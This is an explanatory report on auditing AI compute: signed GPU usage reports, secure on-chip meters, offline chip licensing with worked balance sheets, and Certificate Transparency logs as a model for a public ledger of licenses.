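# Combining signed usage reports from AI chips into an auditable record of compute

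## What a signed usage report contains and what chips can report today

A signed usage report is a message from an AI chip that contains a count of the work the chip has done and a cryptographic signature that ties the count to that chip. AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies use to train and run AI models. Laws now refer to the amount of computation these chips perform, or compute, which is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Both rules relied on figures that developers supplied themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*,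 found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had an independent technical means of checking that such figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run.

Chips that counted their own work could supply a second figure, but each chip's count would be only a small part of it. Suppose a developer spreads a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP evenly over 10,000 chips. Each chip's counter rises by 10²¹, a ten-thousandth of the legal threshold, and it would rise by the same amount if the chip had spent the same time on thousands of small unrelated jobs. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that trusted output from a single chip may not show auditors whether the combined activity breaks a rule. Someone has to gather the reports from all the chips, remove duplicates, notice gaps, add up the rest and compare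 the total with a reference figure. The chips' owner, their maker or a government could do this, but outsiders might have reason to distrust any of them, so the way the total is produced needs to be open to checking as well as the counts. No such record is known to be in operation, and no published design appears to cover the whole process, though several proposals and a few working systems in other fields cover parts of it.

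### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, called a hash, that serves as the data's fingerprint. Changing one digit of the data gives a completely different hash, and if the function is secure, nobody can in practice find two pieces of data with the same hash.

A digital signature uses a secret key and a matching public key. The holder of the secret key combines it with the hash of a message to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the secret key's holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

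The secret key that signs a usage report is stored inside the chip and is usually called the device key. O'Gara and colleagues insist that it must exist nowhere else, since anyone with a copy could forge reports. They therefore prefer chips that generate their own key pair. Creating the key outside the chip, copying it in and deleting the original is less secure, because everyone else has to trust that the original was deleted. The public key is stored in a registry with the chip's ownership record, so a verifier who receives a report can look up the chip, check the signature and learn who owns it.

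A valid signature does not show what software the chip was running. Attestation addresses this by having the chip measure its own low-level software, typically as hashes, and sign the measurements. A remote party then compares them with the values expected from an untampered chip. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-center GPU, already has the main parts needed for attestation. Ansari, relying on a study by the research organisation RAND, lists these as keys that NVIDIA fuses onto the GPU at manufacture, a start-up process that verifies signed firmware, and attestation reports that a separate processor can check.

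These mechanisms can show where a message came from and whether it is intact, but not whether the count in it is true. O'Gara and colleagues point out that nobody can trust the output of a cryptographic module if its input is corrupt, even if the module has processed that input correctly. A chip will sign a false count just as it would a true one, so the reliability of a usage report depends heavily on the component that does the counting.

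### An illustrative report

The layout below is an illustration. It is not a standard, and the values are invented.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip ID | 7F3A-0091 | Lets the verifier find the right public key and the registered owner |
| Session ID | 58 | Changes at every restart, so that the verifier can see when the chip lost power |
| Sequence number | 4,113 | Rises by one with each report, which exposes repeats and gaps |
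| Cumulative counter | 6.23 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Gives all work since manufacture, not only the latest interval |
| License ID | L-2291 | Links the use to the license that allowed it |
| Time | 14 March, 06:00 UTC | Places the count in an accounting period |
| Signature | (a string of digits) | Covers every field above, so that nobody can change one on the way |

Suppose this chip reports its running total once an hour and report 4,112 never arrives. Report 4,111 gave a total of 6.20 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and report 4,113 gives 6.23 × 10²⁰. The collector can tell from the numbering that a report is missing, and from the totals that the chip did 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP over the two hours, but not how much it did in each. If each report covered only the latest hour, the collector would have no record of the work done in the missing hour.

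Repeats are usually just as easy to handle. If the network delivers report 4,113 twice, the chip ID and sequence number match, and the collector keeps one copy. Two *different* reports from the same chip with the number 4,113 and valid signatures are more serious, because either the chip has a fault or somebody has copied its key.

If a chip stops reporting after report 4,113, the numbering shows no gap, so the collector will notice only if it expects a report every hour and checks that each one arrives. The time field helps, but the chip's clock can also be attacked. O'Gara and colleagues mention that owners might speed it up or slow it down through the power supply or the surrounding conditions. A careful collector would also log when it receives each report.

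The license ID refers to a message from a licensing authority that allows one named chip a stated amount of use. The report has no field for the model, the data or the customer. But hourly counts from a company's whole fleet would show when it began a large training run, which is commercially sensitive. O'Gara and colleagues worry that such leaks could intensify competition between developers, since rivals would see how far ahead the others were. Daily reports would reveal less than hourly ones.

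### Clock cycles, chip-hours and FLOP

The counter could record clock cycles, chip-hours or FLOP, and these can give very different measures of the same use. For example, in one hour at full load, a chip with a clock that ticks 1.5 billion times a second and a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would record 5.4 × 10¹² clock cycles, one chip-hour and 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. In practice, data often arrive too slowly to keep the arithmetic units busy. At 40 percent of full load, the FLOP count falls to 1.44 × 10¹⁸, while the other two counts stay the same. If the chip sits idle for the hour, the FLOP count is zero, the chip-hour count is still one, and the number of cycles depends on whether the chip slows its clock to save power.

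Clock cycles are the simplest to count, because the counter needs no connection to the arithmetic units. But a new chip can do far more work per cycle than an old one, so adding cycles across chip models requires a conversion table.

Chip-hours have the same weakness, but they have the large advantage that cloud providers already log them for billing. Ansari rates such records as deployable now. Each provider's logs cover only its own customers and leave out chips that companies run in their own buildings. Chip-hours also give only an upper limit on the work done. On the imaginary chip, 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent load takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 10,000 chips. An auditor who saw only the chip-hours could conclude that the chips had performed at most 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

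The laws use FLOP as their unit, and it follows the actual arithmetic most closely. Counting it requires rules for number formats, because chips work with numbers of 16 bits, 8 bits and other lengths. An 8-bit operation is less work than a 16-bit one, so a bare total hides the mix. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites workload analyses that attribute more than 90 percent of the floating-point operations in large language models to matrix multiplications. These multiplications run on specialised tensor cores, so a counter attached only to the general-purpose cores would miss nearly all of the arithmetic. A FLOP total also does not separate training a model from answering its users' questions. O'Gara and colleagues want meters to cover memory traffic, traffic off the chip, total instructions and tensor-core use alongside arithmetic,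 which would give an auditor more evidence.

### What a secure meter needs

A secure meter is an on-chip counter that the chip's owner cannot reset or alter. AI chips already have performance counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and data movement between chips, which engineers use to find errors and slow code. O'Gara and colleagues find these counters unfit for oversight because the user controls them and can reset them to zero. They ask for a meter whose value the user cannot control and which resets only in permitted circumstances, such as when a license is renewed. The chip must also protect the value on its way from the meter to the part that signs it, so that an attacker cannot change it in between.

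Permitted resets are a problem for a cumulative report, because its lifetime total must never decrease. O'Gara and colleagues describe a separate component to store this total, a monotonic counter, which can only increase and keeps its value when the power is off.

A permanent counter for FLOP is difficult to make because the count changes many billions of times a second, while flash memory, which holds its contents without power, is slow to write and wears out with use. The suggested compromise is to keep the running value in fast memory, copy it to flash about once an hour, and add a capacitor with enough charge to save the last value if the power fails. Without the capacitor, an owner could repeatedly cut the power after 59 minutes, and the permanent total would hardly increase. A cheaper option is to add a fixed amount to the total at each restart. A large enough amount would stop owners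 from hiding work this way, but it would also make honest owners' totals include work their chips never did.

### What current chips offer

Products on sale fall well short of this. Monfared and colleagues write that even the H100 has no sealed logging, meaning a usage record protected from tampering by a dishonest operator. A privileged host, the computer that controls the GPU with full administrative rights, can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. They state this as a premise and do not test it experimentally. It is consistent with Ansari's account, in which the counters were originally for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces.

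NVIDIA also sells a confidential-computing mode, which isolates work on the GPU from the host. Monfared and colleagues doubt that it would withstand a determined owner. Other researchers have reverse-engineered its internals and demonstrated practical, low-cost ways to break it, and NVIDIA itself excludes advanced physical attacks from the mode's protections. The mode was designed to protect a cloud customer from the cloud provider. A usage meter is harder to protect because the adversary owns the chip and has unlimited time to attack it.

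Their alternative does not need trusted counters. A remote challenger sends the GPU a puzzle that contains a fresh random number, checks the answer and records how long it took. Some puzzles consist of matrix multiplications that load the tensor cores, some fill the memory, and some are long chains of steps that the chip cannot do in parallel. The challenger accepts that the chip is working at a rate of at least λ puzzles per second only if the average time per round is no more than 1/λ seconds. A chip that is busy with something else answers late. Monfared and colleagues present the measurements as heuristic indicators and do not claim that they fully resist an adversary. The puzzles also use power and produce heat. Another drawback for an account of compute is that a late answer suggests the chip was occupied but gives no total to add to those of other chips.

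Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into four classes, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and puts on-chip metering in the third, "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The cheapest design in the literature reuses the chip's existing performance counters. Ansari considers it the weakest against an adversary and would keep it for domestic rules under which providers cooperate. A treaty between rivals would need something like an auxiliary processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that monitors the chip. Citing earlier work, Ansari estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years for development, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. These ratings come from a review of publications, which adopted the more cautious view where sources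 disagreed, and nobody has yet tested them by trying to build a meter.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

The closest thing in use is a monitoring service from NVIDIA. *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* presented it in December 2025 as an optional tool for keeping GPUs healthy and busy. NVIDIA (2026) announced general availability in May, under the name Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a small program, the agent, on the machines that house the GPUs. The agent streams readings on utilization, power, temperature, errors and network links to NVIDIA's cloud, where the customer sees them on a dashboard. The service is free, and the agent's source code is public. The agent only reads data, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, stresses that NVIDIA cannot use it to switch a GPU off.

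Part of the service does use signatures from the chip. The agent obtains integrity measurements from the GPU, signed using certificates on the device, and sends them to an NVIDIA attestation service. That service compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. According to NVIDIA, this works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Owners of older Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, get the monitoring but not the attestation.

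NVIDIA's post describes a signature on the integrity evidence but mentions none on the utilization readings, and it describes no lifetime total of work. The readings pass through software on a host that the operator controls, and Monfared and colleagues say an operator in that position can forge or suppress counters. Passing the integrity check is good evidence that a genuine GPU with the expected firmware is present, but it provides little evidence of how much that GPU computed.

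The service is no longer voluntary everywhere. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in that region had to enrol if they wanted official partner status, while participation stayed voluntary elsewhere. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neocloud providers (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. To combat smuggling, these customers are to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that NVIDIA had disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty for refusal.

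NVIDIA says current coverage is over 100,000 data-center GPUs. For scale, O'Gara and colleagues give the same figure, more than 100,000 H100s, as an example of what one frontier developer uses to train its systems. Still, the November requirement matters for usage reporting because it shows that a chip maker can require remote reporting from some of its customers. So far, the requirement covers which chips a provider has and where they are.

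### Questions for any record of compute

In Fleet Intelligence, one company makes the chips, collects their reports and checks them. That may be enough for export audits of its own products. A record that other companies or governments will rely on raises more questions, which the designers of working systems for web certificates, private statistics and electricity bills have also had to answer.

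- Who signs? The chip, its owner and the cloud provider can each sign a figure, and a signature is worth no more than the independence of whoever holds the key.
- How does the collector batch the reports? At some point it has to close a set, commit to its contents and total it, or the sum will keep changing under the auditor's hands.
- How does it remove duplicates? Repeated messages are easy to spot. Work that two chips share, and that both count, is harder.
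- What happens when a report is missing? The collector can wait, estimate, or assume the worst.
- What does anyone compare the total with? It could be the licenses issued, the capacity of the chips, or a second meter.
- Who checks the result, and what can they see without learning the trade secrets of the companies in it?

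## Offline licensing: compute allowances issued chip by chip

The license ID in the sample report comes from a proposal called offline licensing, under which an AI chip would need a new license each time it used up the last one. The scheme is meant to keep stolen or smuggled chips from staying useful for long, and to let a regulator who learned of a dangerous AI capability stop issuing licenses. It would also help with accounting, because the licensing authority has to know how much use it has granted each chip, and the usage reports can be checked against that figure.

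In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. It proposes operating licenses that a manufacturer or regulator would renew periodically for each data-center chip, much like the licenses that unlock proprietary software. That same month, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND paper by Kulp, Gonzales and others, proposed a similar scheme. As Ansari summarises it, extra logic would cap the H100's existing performance counters at a value that the license sets. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites a commercial precedent, Intel's On Demand service, which remotely activates features on processors that customers already own.

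Both 2024 reports surveyed many mechanisms without working out a specific licensing design. Petrie (2024) proposed one in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. He wanted the simplest version that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update, including to chips already sold.

### The license file and the checks on it

Petrie's license is a small file that contains a chip ID, a license ID and a number of clock cycles, all signed by the authority. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time, which is easy to write rules about. Chips also tend to have several clocks, so comparing them might expose tampering.

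His example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At an illustrative clock speed of 1.7 billion cycles a second (1.7 GHz), the license lasts about 6.8 days of continuous running. If the chip slows its clock to 1.2 GHz to save power, the same license lasts 9.6 days.

Before accepting a license, the chip makes four checks:

- The chip ID in the file must match its own. Otherwise an owner could load one license onto thousands of chips.
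- The license ID must be higher than that of any license the chip has used before, so that nobody can use a license twice.
- The allowance must be a reasonable number. Petrie's example of an unreasonable one is a negative number.
- The signature must match the file's contents and the authority's public key. The chip's firmware contains that key, and the manufacturer's own signature on the firmware prevents an owner from swapping in a different one.

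If the license passes, the chip stores the license ID in secure memory and adds the allowance to a meter. The meter counts down with the clock, unlike the cumulative counter in a usage report, which only rises. When the meter reaches zero, the chip looks for another license. Petrie would let the chip store several licenses so that honest owners are not interrupted.

The scheme is called offline because the chip needs no network connection. An owner with an isolated data center can collect the chip IDs, send them to the authority (by email, in the simplest case) and load the files it returns. Petrie leaves open who the authority should be, though he would rather not give the decision to chip makers.

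A large training run would need many of these license files. The imaginary chip from the previous section has a 1.5 GHz clock, and 10,000 of them needed 29 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Each chip would run for about 3.75 × 10¹⁵ cycles in that time and need four licenses of Petrie's size, so the whole run would need 40,000. Nothing in the files would mark them as belonging to one run. Al Ramiah and colleagues raise the related worry that a developer could get around limits on single chips by splitting a large run into many pieces that each stay under the limit. The authority can work out how much use it has granted an owner in total, but it has to add up the licenses itself.

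### Balancing one chip's account

Petrie does not discuss bookkeeping, but his design implies a simple balance for every chip:

allowance issued = used + forfeited + unspent

If all four figures are counted from the day of manufacture, there is no opening balance to carry forward. The issued figure comes from the authority's ledger of signed licenses, which it could also publish. The used figure comes from the chip's cumulative counter. Unspent allowance is what remains on the meter plus any licenses the owner holds but has not yet loaded.

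The forfeited term exists because, in the basic design, a chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. To keep it, the chip would need permanent memory that only the chip can rewrite. With ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the contents while the meter was full, run the chip until the meter was nearly empty, and then restore the copy. Petrie accepts the loss so that the design can be built quickly.

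Allowance can disappear in two other ways. Petrie suggests that a chip with several usage meters should throw away its remaining allowance if their readings disagree, since someone may have tampered with a meter. The rule about license IDs can also destroy allowance by accident. If an owner loads license 7 before licenses 5 and 6, the chip will never accept 5 or 6, and the accountant has to write them off.

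Suppose the authority has issued chip A three licenses of 1.0 × 10¹⁵ cycles each. The chip used 0.8 × 10¹⁵ cycles of the first license before a power failure wiped out the remaining 0.2 × 10¹⁵. It used all of the second and has used 0.6 × 10¹⁵ cycles of the third so far. The account balances because the 3.0 × 10¹⁵ cycles issued equal the sum of 2.4 × 10¹⁵ used, 0.2 × 10¹⁵ forfeited and 0.4 × 10¹⁵ unspent.

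If nobody had reported the power failure, the account would be short by 0.2, or about 33 hours of running at 1.7 GHz. An accountant could not tell whether the power failure had destroyed that allowance or the chip had worked for 33 hours with its counter disconnected. The account can therefore balance only if somebody reports each power cycle and how much allowance it destroyed.

The session ID in the sample report would show that chip A had restarted, but not how much of its allowance it had lost. An accountant could work that out by subtraction. If the chip had loaded 1.0 in that session and its counter rose by 0.8, it must have lost 0.2. But a forfeited amount calculated this way always makes the account balance. If the counter had missed 33 hours of work, those hours would be counted as forfeited. It would be better for the chip to save the meter reading at the moment the power fails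 and sign it after the restart. Failing that, the accountant can compare chips on the same power supply, which should have gone down together, and have any chip that keeps forfeiting far more than the others inspected in person.

Some tolerance is unavoidable if the chip saves its lifetime count only once an hour. At 1.7 GHz, one power cut can then erase at most 0.006 × 10¹⁵ cycles, which is small next to the 0.2 × 10¹⁵ in the example. But an owner who restarted every chip once a day could erase up to an hour in 24, or about 4 percent, from the record, so the tolerance should depend on how often a chip restarts.

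Chip B reports 2.3 used, but the authority's ledger shows only 2.0 issued. A chip that follows Petrie's rules cannot run for longer than its licenses allow, so either the chip's counter is faulty or it has drawn on a license that is missing from the ledger.

The quickest test is to have the chip sign the highest license ID it has accepted. If the ledger ends at license 2 and the chip has accepted license 3, the ledger is incomplete. The omission may be a clerical error, in which case the owner can produce the file for license 3, and the authority's signature on it will show that the owner did nothing wrong. License 3 may also be a forgery. Al Ramiah and colleagues list forged licenses as a key risk of the scheme, and a thief with the authority's secret key could make licenses that pass all four checks. To guard against this, Petrie proposes requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps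 two-thirds of an approved group. The balance can also reveal the theft afterwards, because a forged license allows more use than the ledger covers.

If the highest license ID does match the ledger, the more likely explanations are that the counter runs fast or that the chip accepted the same license twice. Someone would then have to examine the chip.

### Adding up a data center

The ledger shows 3.0 issued to a third chip, C, which reports 2.1 used, nothing forfeited and 0.6 unspent. That leaves 0.3 unexplained, or about two days of running.

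| Chip | Issued | Used | Forfeited | Unspent | Accounted for | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| C | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| Total | 8.0 | 6.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0 |

*Invented figures, in units of 10¹⁵ clock cycles.*

Two of the three chips do not balance, but an auditor who received only the bottom row would pass this data center because the total balances.

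The authority may have issued a license for 0.3 to chip B and mistakenly entered it in the ledger under chip C. Checking the chip ID in the signed file would quickly settle this. But the same figures would appear if chip B's counter ran fast while chip C did two days of unrecorded work, because the surplus on B would hide the deficit on C. With 10,000 chips, there is far more room for such cancellation, whether by chance or because an owner has arranged it.

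The accountant therefore has to check each chip before adding anything up. A useful summary for the whole site would give the number of chips out of balance and the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0.6 here, not zero. Checking chip by chip also postpones the conversion between old and new chip models, since that conversion doesn't affect whether each chip's account balances.

### Stockpiled licenses

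An account can balance and still hide something a regulator would want to know. Suppose an owner collects a license for a chip every week but runs the chip only half the time. After a year the owner has 26 unused licenses, enough for about 177 days of continuous running. The account would correctly list them as unspent, but if the authority stopped issuing licenses in an emergency, the chip could keep running for almost six months.

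Petrie calls this license stockpiling. He proposes that the authority grant new licenses only after checking a statement, signed by the chip, of which licenses it has used. Because license IDs can only go up, the authority can tell from the highest one used how many later licenses are unused. Allowing two unused licenses per chip would limit the stockpile to a little under 14 days. A lower limit makes a halt more effective but gives owners less protection against delays, and Petrie leaves the choice of limit to the regulator.

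The proof shows that the chip loaded a license, but not that it did the work. This matters little when the allowance is in clock cycles, because the allowance runs down for as long as the clock runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues instead describe the allowance as a budget of FLOP. A chip with a FLOP budget could load a license, sit idle with the power on and keep the allowance for as long as the owner liked.

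*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a stronger condition, in which a new license could depend on auditors having received evidence that the chips' ongoing use complied with agreed rules. Making licenses depend on plain usage reports would work the same way. An owner who needs a license next week would have a good reason to send this week's figures, so fewer chips would stop reporting. The accountant would still have to decide what to enter for those that did.

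### Scarce memory for used licenses

The rule against using a license twice works only if the chip keeps a reliable record of used license IDs. Petrie recommends storing this record in eFuses, which are tiny fuses that a chip can burn once and never restore. Chips already use them to stop owners from going back to old firmware. However, eFuse space is limited. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits, and it is unclear from NVIDIA's public documents how much room the H100 has left.

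If each license burns one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses can accept 100 licenses in its lifetime. At 6.8 days per license, the fuses would run out in less than two years. Petrie proposes issuing larger licenses. With an allowance of about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles per license, 100 fuses would last for five years of continuous running.

Larger licenses conserve fuses only if the chip rarely restarts. In the basic design, every restart wipes the meter, so the chip needs a new license each time, however large the last one was. A chip restarted once a week would use up its 100 fuses in just under two years. With larger licenses, each power failure also wipes out more allowance, and a stockpile of two or three licenses lasts longer. It seems hard to keep both losses and stockpiles small while making 100 fuses last a long time.

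Petrie also describes a way to avoid this problem. At each start, the chip would generate a request containing random data, and the authority would sign a license for that request alone. The chip would not have to remember old licenses, because none would match the new request. This would require more traffic between the owner and the authority.

### Physical attacks and embedded security blocks

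Petrie acknowledges that a firmware design will not stop a capable physical attack. An attacker might cut or alter the wires that carry the meter's signals. Petrie and Aarne describe another attack, which installs altered firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the manufacturer's signature. On a chip without protection against this, the check can wrongly pass. Petrie still argues for going ahead because such attacks may need expensive equipment and may be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the firmware version as easy to implement but low on resistance to tampering.

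Altered firmware is worse for the accounts than a broken counter, because an owner who controls the firmware can make the chip report figures that balance, such as one license used for each one issued. Checking the balance can catch faults, lost records and careless cheating, but not a chip that reports false but consistent figures. Petrie would add unannounced inspections to look for signs of tampering and confirm that the chips are where they should be.

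In 2024 he thought a firmware proof of concept might take three months and a sturdier version six months. But two years later, Ansari still knew of no working on-chip meter.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes stronger hardware, with thousands of small circuits called security blocks spread throughout the chip. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. It generates its own random number, or nonce, and accepts only a license the authority has signed for that nonce. Its allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on and falls by one with each operation the block permits. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. Ansari sees a weakness in the layout because the blocks are exposed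 across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

The new design would make the accountant's job much bigger. Petrie calculates that a million chips, each with 1,000 blocks using two licenses per block per day, would need 36 trillion licenses over five years. Those inputs multiply to about 3.65 trillion; a total of 36 trillion would require about 10,000 blocks per chip. Even at the smaller count, each chip would use 2,000 licenses a day, compared with about one a week in the 2024 design.

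The licenses would also be harder to track. A random nonce does not identify a chip, so the authority would have to record which chip sent each one. Nonces have no sequence either, so a missing entry would leave no visible gap. Petrie offers a variant that might be easier to audit, in which each block combines a fixed ID with a count of the licenses it has used. The block would record the count in antifuses, which it can set only once, and he estimates that 2,000 of them would cover daily licenses for five years. The number of antifuses set would be a permanent tally to compare with the authority's ledger.

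Petrie suggests, as future work, that the blocks could produce an audit log, with each block signing for the computations it had allowed. Thousands of separate counts would be much harder to falsify consistently than one. But a block needs a secret key to sign anything, and in the main design the blocks hold only the authority's public key. Petrie counts that as a strength because it leaves an attacker no secret to extract, and a signed log would give up that advantage.

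## Certificate Transparency as a model for a public log of licenses

The accounts in the previous section depend on a ledger that the licensing authority writes itself. The authority could secretly supply its own data center by signing and delivering licenses without recording them in the ledger. The chips would run as usual, and an outside accountant would find nothing wrong unless the data center sent in honest usage reports. Websites once had a similar problem with certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for their identity. Engineers responded by building public logs of certificates, and these could be adapted to licenses.

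### The false certificates of 2011

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it must check that it has not reached an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain domain name. Organisations called certificate authorities sign these statements, and each browser has a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts. Any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any domain. MIT Technology Review's *Fake Certificates Reveal Flaws in the Internet's Security* quoted a report's warning that the authorities were under the jurisdiction of around 50 countries, any of which could conceivably compel an authority to create false certificates for spying.

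The 2011 breach of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, showed how much harm undetected fraudulent certificates could do. Intruders were in its systems by 17 June, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*, and nobody noticed for more than a month. They issued 531 fraudulent certificates for 344 domain names. The *Interim Report* on the investigation by Fox-IT, a security firm, says DigiNotar discovered 128 of these in a routine check on 19 July, another 129 a day later and 75 more by 27 July, or 332 in all. One that it had not found was for google.com, and for weeks somebody used it to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. That certificate came to light on 28 August, when its contents appeared online, and DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

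ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, noted in *Operation Black Tulip* that an independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year against a European standard for certificate authorities. The audits did not prevent the break-in, and Google had no list where it could have seen a certificate issued in its name.

### Merkle trees and signed roots

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed that certificate authorities submit every new certificate to public logs that anyone can read and that even the operator cannot rewrite without being detected. Browsers would reject certificates that came without evidence of logging, so the authorities would have little choice but to log them. An authority could still sign a false certificate, but the domain's owner could find it in the logs.

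Each log is a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that ends in a single hash at the top. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until only the top hash, called the root, is left. With four entries, A to D, the tree looks like this:

```
             root
            /    \
           p      q
          / \    / \
         a   b  c   d
         |   |  |   |
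         A   B  C   D
```

Here a is the hash of entry A, p is the hash of a and b, and the root is the hash of p and q. Before hashing, the operator puts a byte with the value 0 in front of each entry and a byte with the value 1 in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. The operator then signs the root along with the time and the number of entries, and this one signature covers the whole tree.

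Someone who holds entry C and the signed root can check that C is in the log with just two more hashes, d and p:

1. Hash C to get c.
2. Hash c together with d to get q.
3. Hash p together with q, and compare the result with the signed root.

If they match, C is in the log. If the operator had changed a single digit of C after signing, c, q and the root would all be different. The two extra hashes, d and p, are called an inclusion proof. The order within each pair matters, and the entry's position determines it. Counting from zero, C is at position 2, which is 10 in binary. The last digit, 0, means that the first partner, d, goes on the right, and the 1 before it means that the second partner, p, goes on the left.

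Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

A different proof, called a consistency proof, shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. If the log grows from four entries to seven, the new root is the hash of the old root combined with a hash that covers the three new entries. Anyone who kept the old root can ask for that second hash, combine the two and compare the result with the new signed root. If the operator had removed or altered A in the meantime, the two would not match. The proof takes a few more hashes when the old log's size is not a power of two, but never more than 21 for a log of a million entries.

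### Promises, deadlines and monitors

A website owner wants a certificate at once, but a log operator may take hours to update a large tree. The operator therefore returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay. The website sends this promise to browsers along with the certificate. A browser checks the signature on the promise but usually relies on others to check whether the operator kept the promise.

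A false certificate can work for a period before anyone can see it in the log. In 2013, Laurie, Langley and Kasper put the maximum length of this period at one merge delay, the operator's deadline for adding a certificate to the log. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) doubled that, because an operator may answer queries with a signed root that is already one merge delay old. With a 24-hour deadline, the certificate could stay hidden for 48 hours. The 2013 text is also inconsistent about what the operator must do by the deadline, as the opening post of a mailing-list discussion, *Maximum Merge Delay*, points out. The operator must at least have signed a root that covers the certificate, but it is unclear whether the operator must also have published that root.

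Monitors fetch every new log entry, confirm that the entries produce the signed root, and look for certificates that concern them, such as any for google.com. If the log operator fails to provide entries for a long time, Laurie and colleagues advise monitors to treat that as misconduct. A domain owner who finds a false certificate can ask the authority to revoke it, or ask browser makers to drop the authority.

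### The record so far

In September 2015, Google found a certificate entry for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. A Symantec brand had created it, and Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, said it was a test. Google required Symantec to log all its certificates from then on, and after further problems Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates altogether in 2018.

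A log entry is useful only if someone looks for it. Starting in February 2024, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued a dozen certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not learn of them until September 2025, even though it offers its customers a log-monitoring service.

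Logs can also break, as DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log did in 2021 when a single bit changed, probably because of a hardware fault. The entries no longer matched the root that DigiCert had signed, and an append-only log cannot be repaired by changing it back. The damage to websites was small because they can show promises from more than one log, a precaution that Laurie and colleagues had recommended in case browsers stopped trusting a log.

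Deliberate fraud by an operator is harder to handle. An operator could keep two versions of a log, one with a false certificate and one without, and show the first to the victim's browser and the second to everyone else. Each version would have its own signed roots and valid inclusion and consistency proofs. Under the 2013 specification, browsers and monitors were expected to catch this by gossip, which meant exchanging the roots they had seen. Two conflicting roots signed by the same operator would prove fraud. The specification left the method of exchange for a later document, and the revision published eight years later still did not provide one. The revision called gossip an active area of research and concluded that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, whereas the 2013 text had described the logs as "untrusted".

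A more practical defence is to use witnesses, independent parties that each remember the last root they signed. When the operator presents a new root, a witness asks for a consistency proof from the old one and countersigns only if the proof is valid. An honest witness therefore never signs two conflicting versions of the same log.

How much witnesses help depends on how many signatures users require. If there are five witnesses and a root needs three signatures, a single dishonest witness lets the operator get two versions of the log signed. The operator shows one version to two of the honest witnesses and the other version to the remaining two, and the dishonest witness signs both. If a root needs four signatures, the operator has to corrupt three witnesses. In general, with n witnesses and k required signatures, getting a second version signed takes at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses,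 or none if that figure is zero or less. With five witnesses and two required signatures, for example, two honest witnesses could sign one version and two others the second. However, if four of the five must sign, two witnesses who are offline or unwilling can stop the log.

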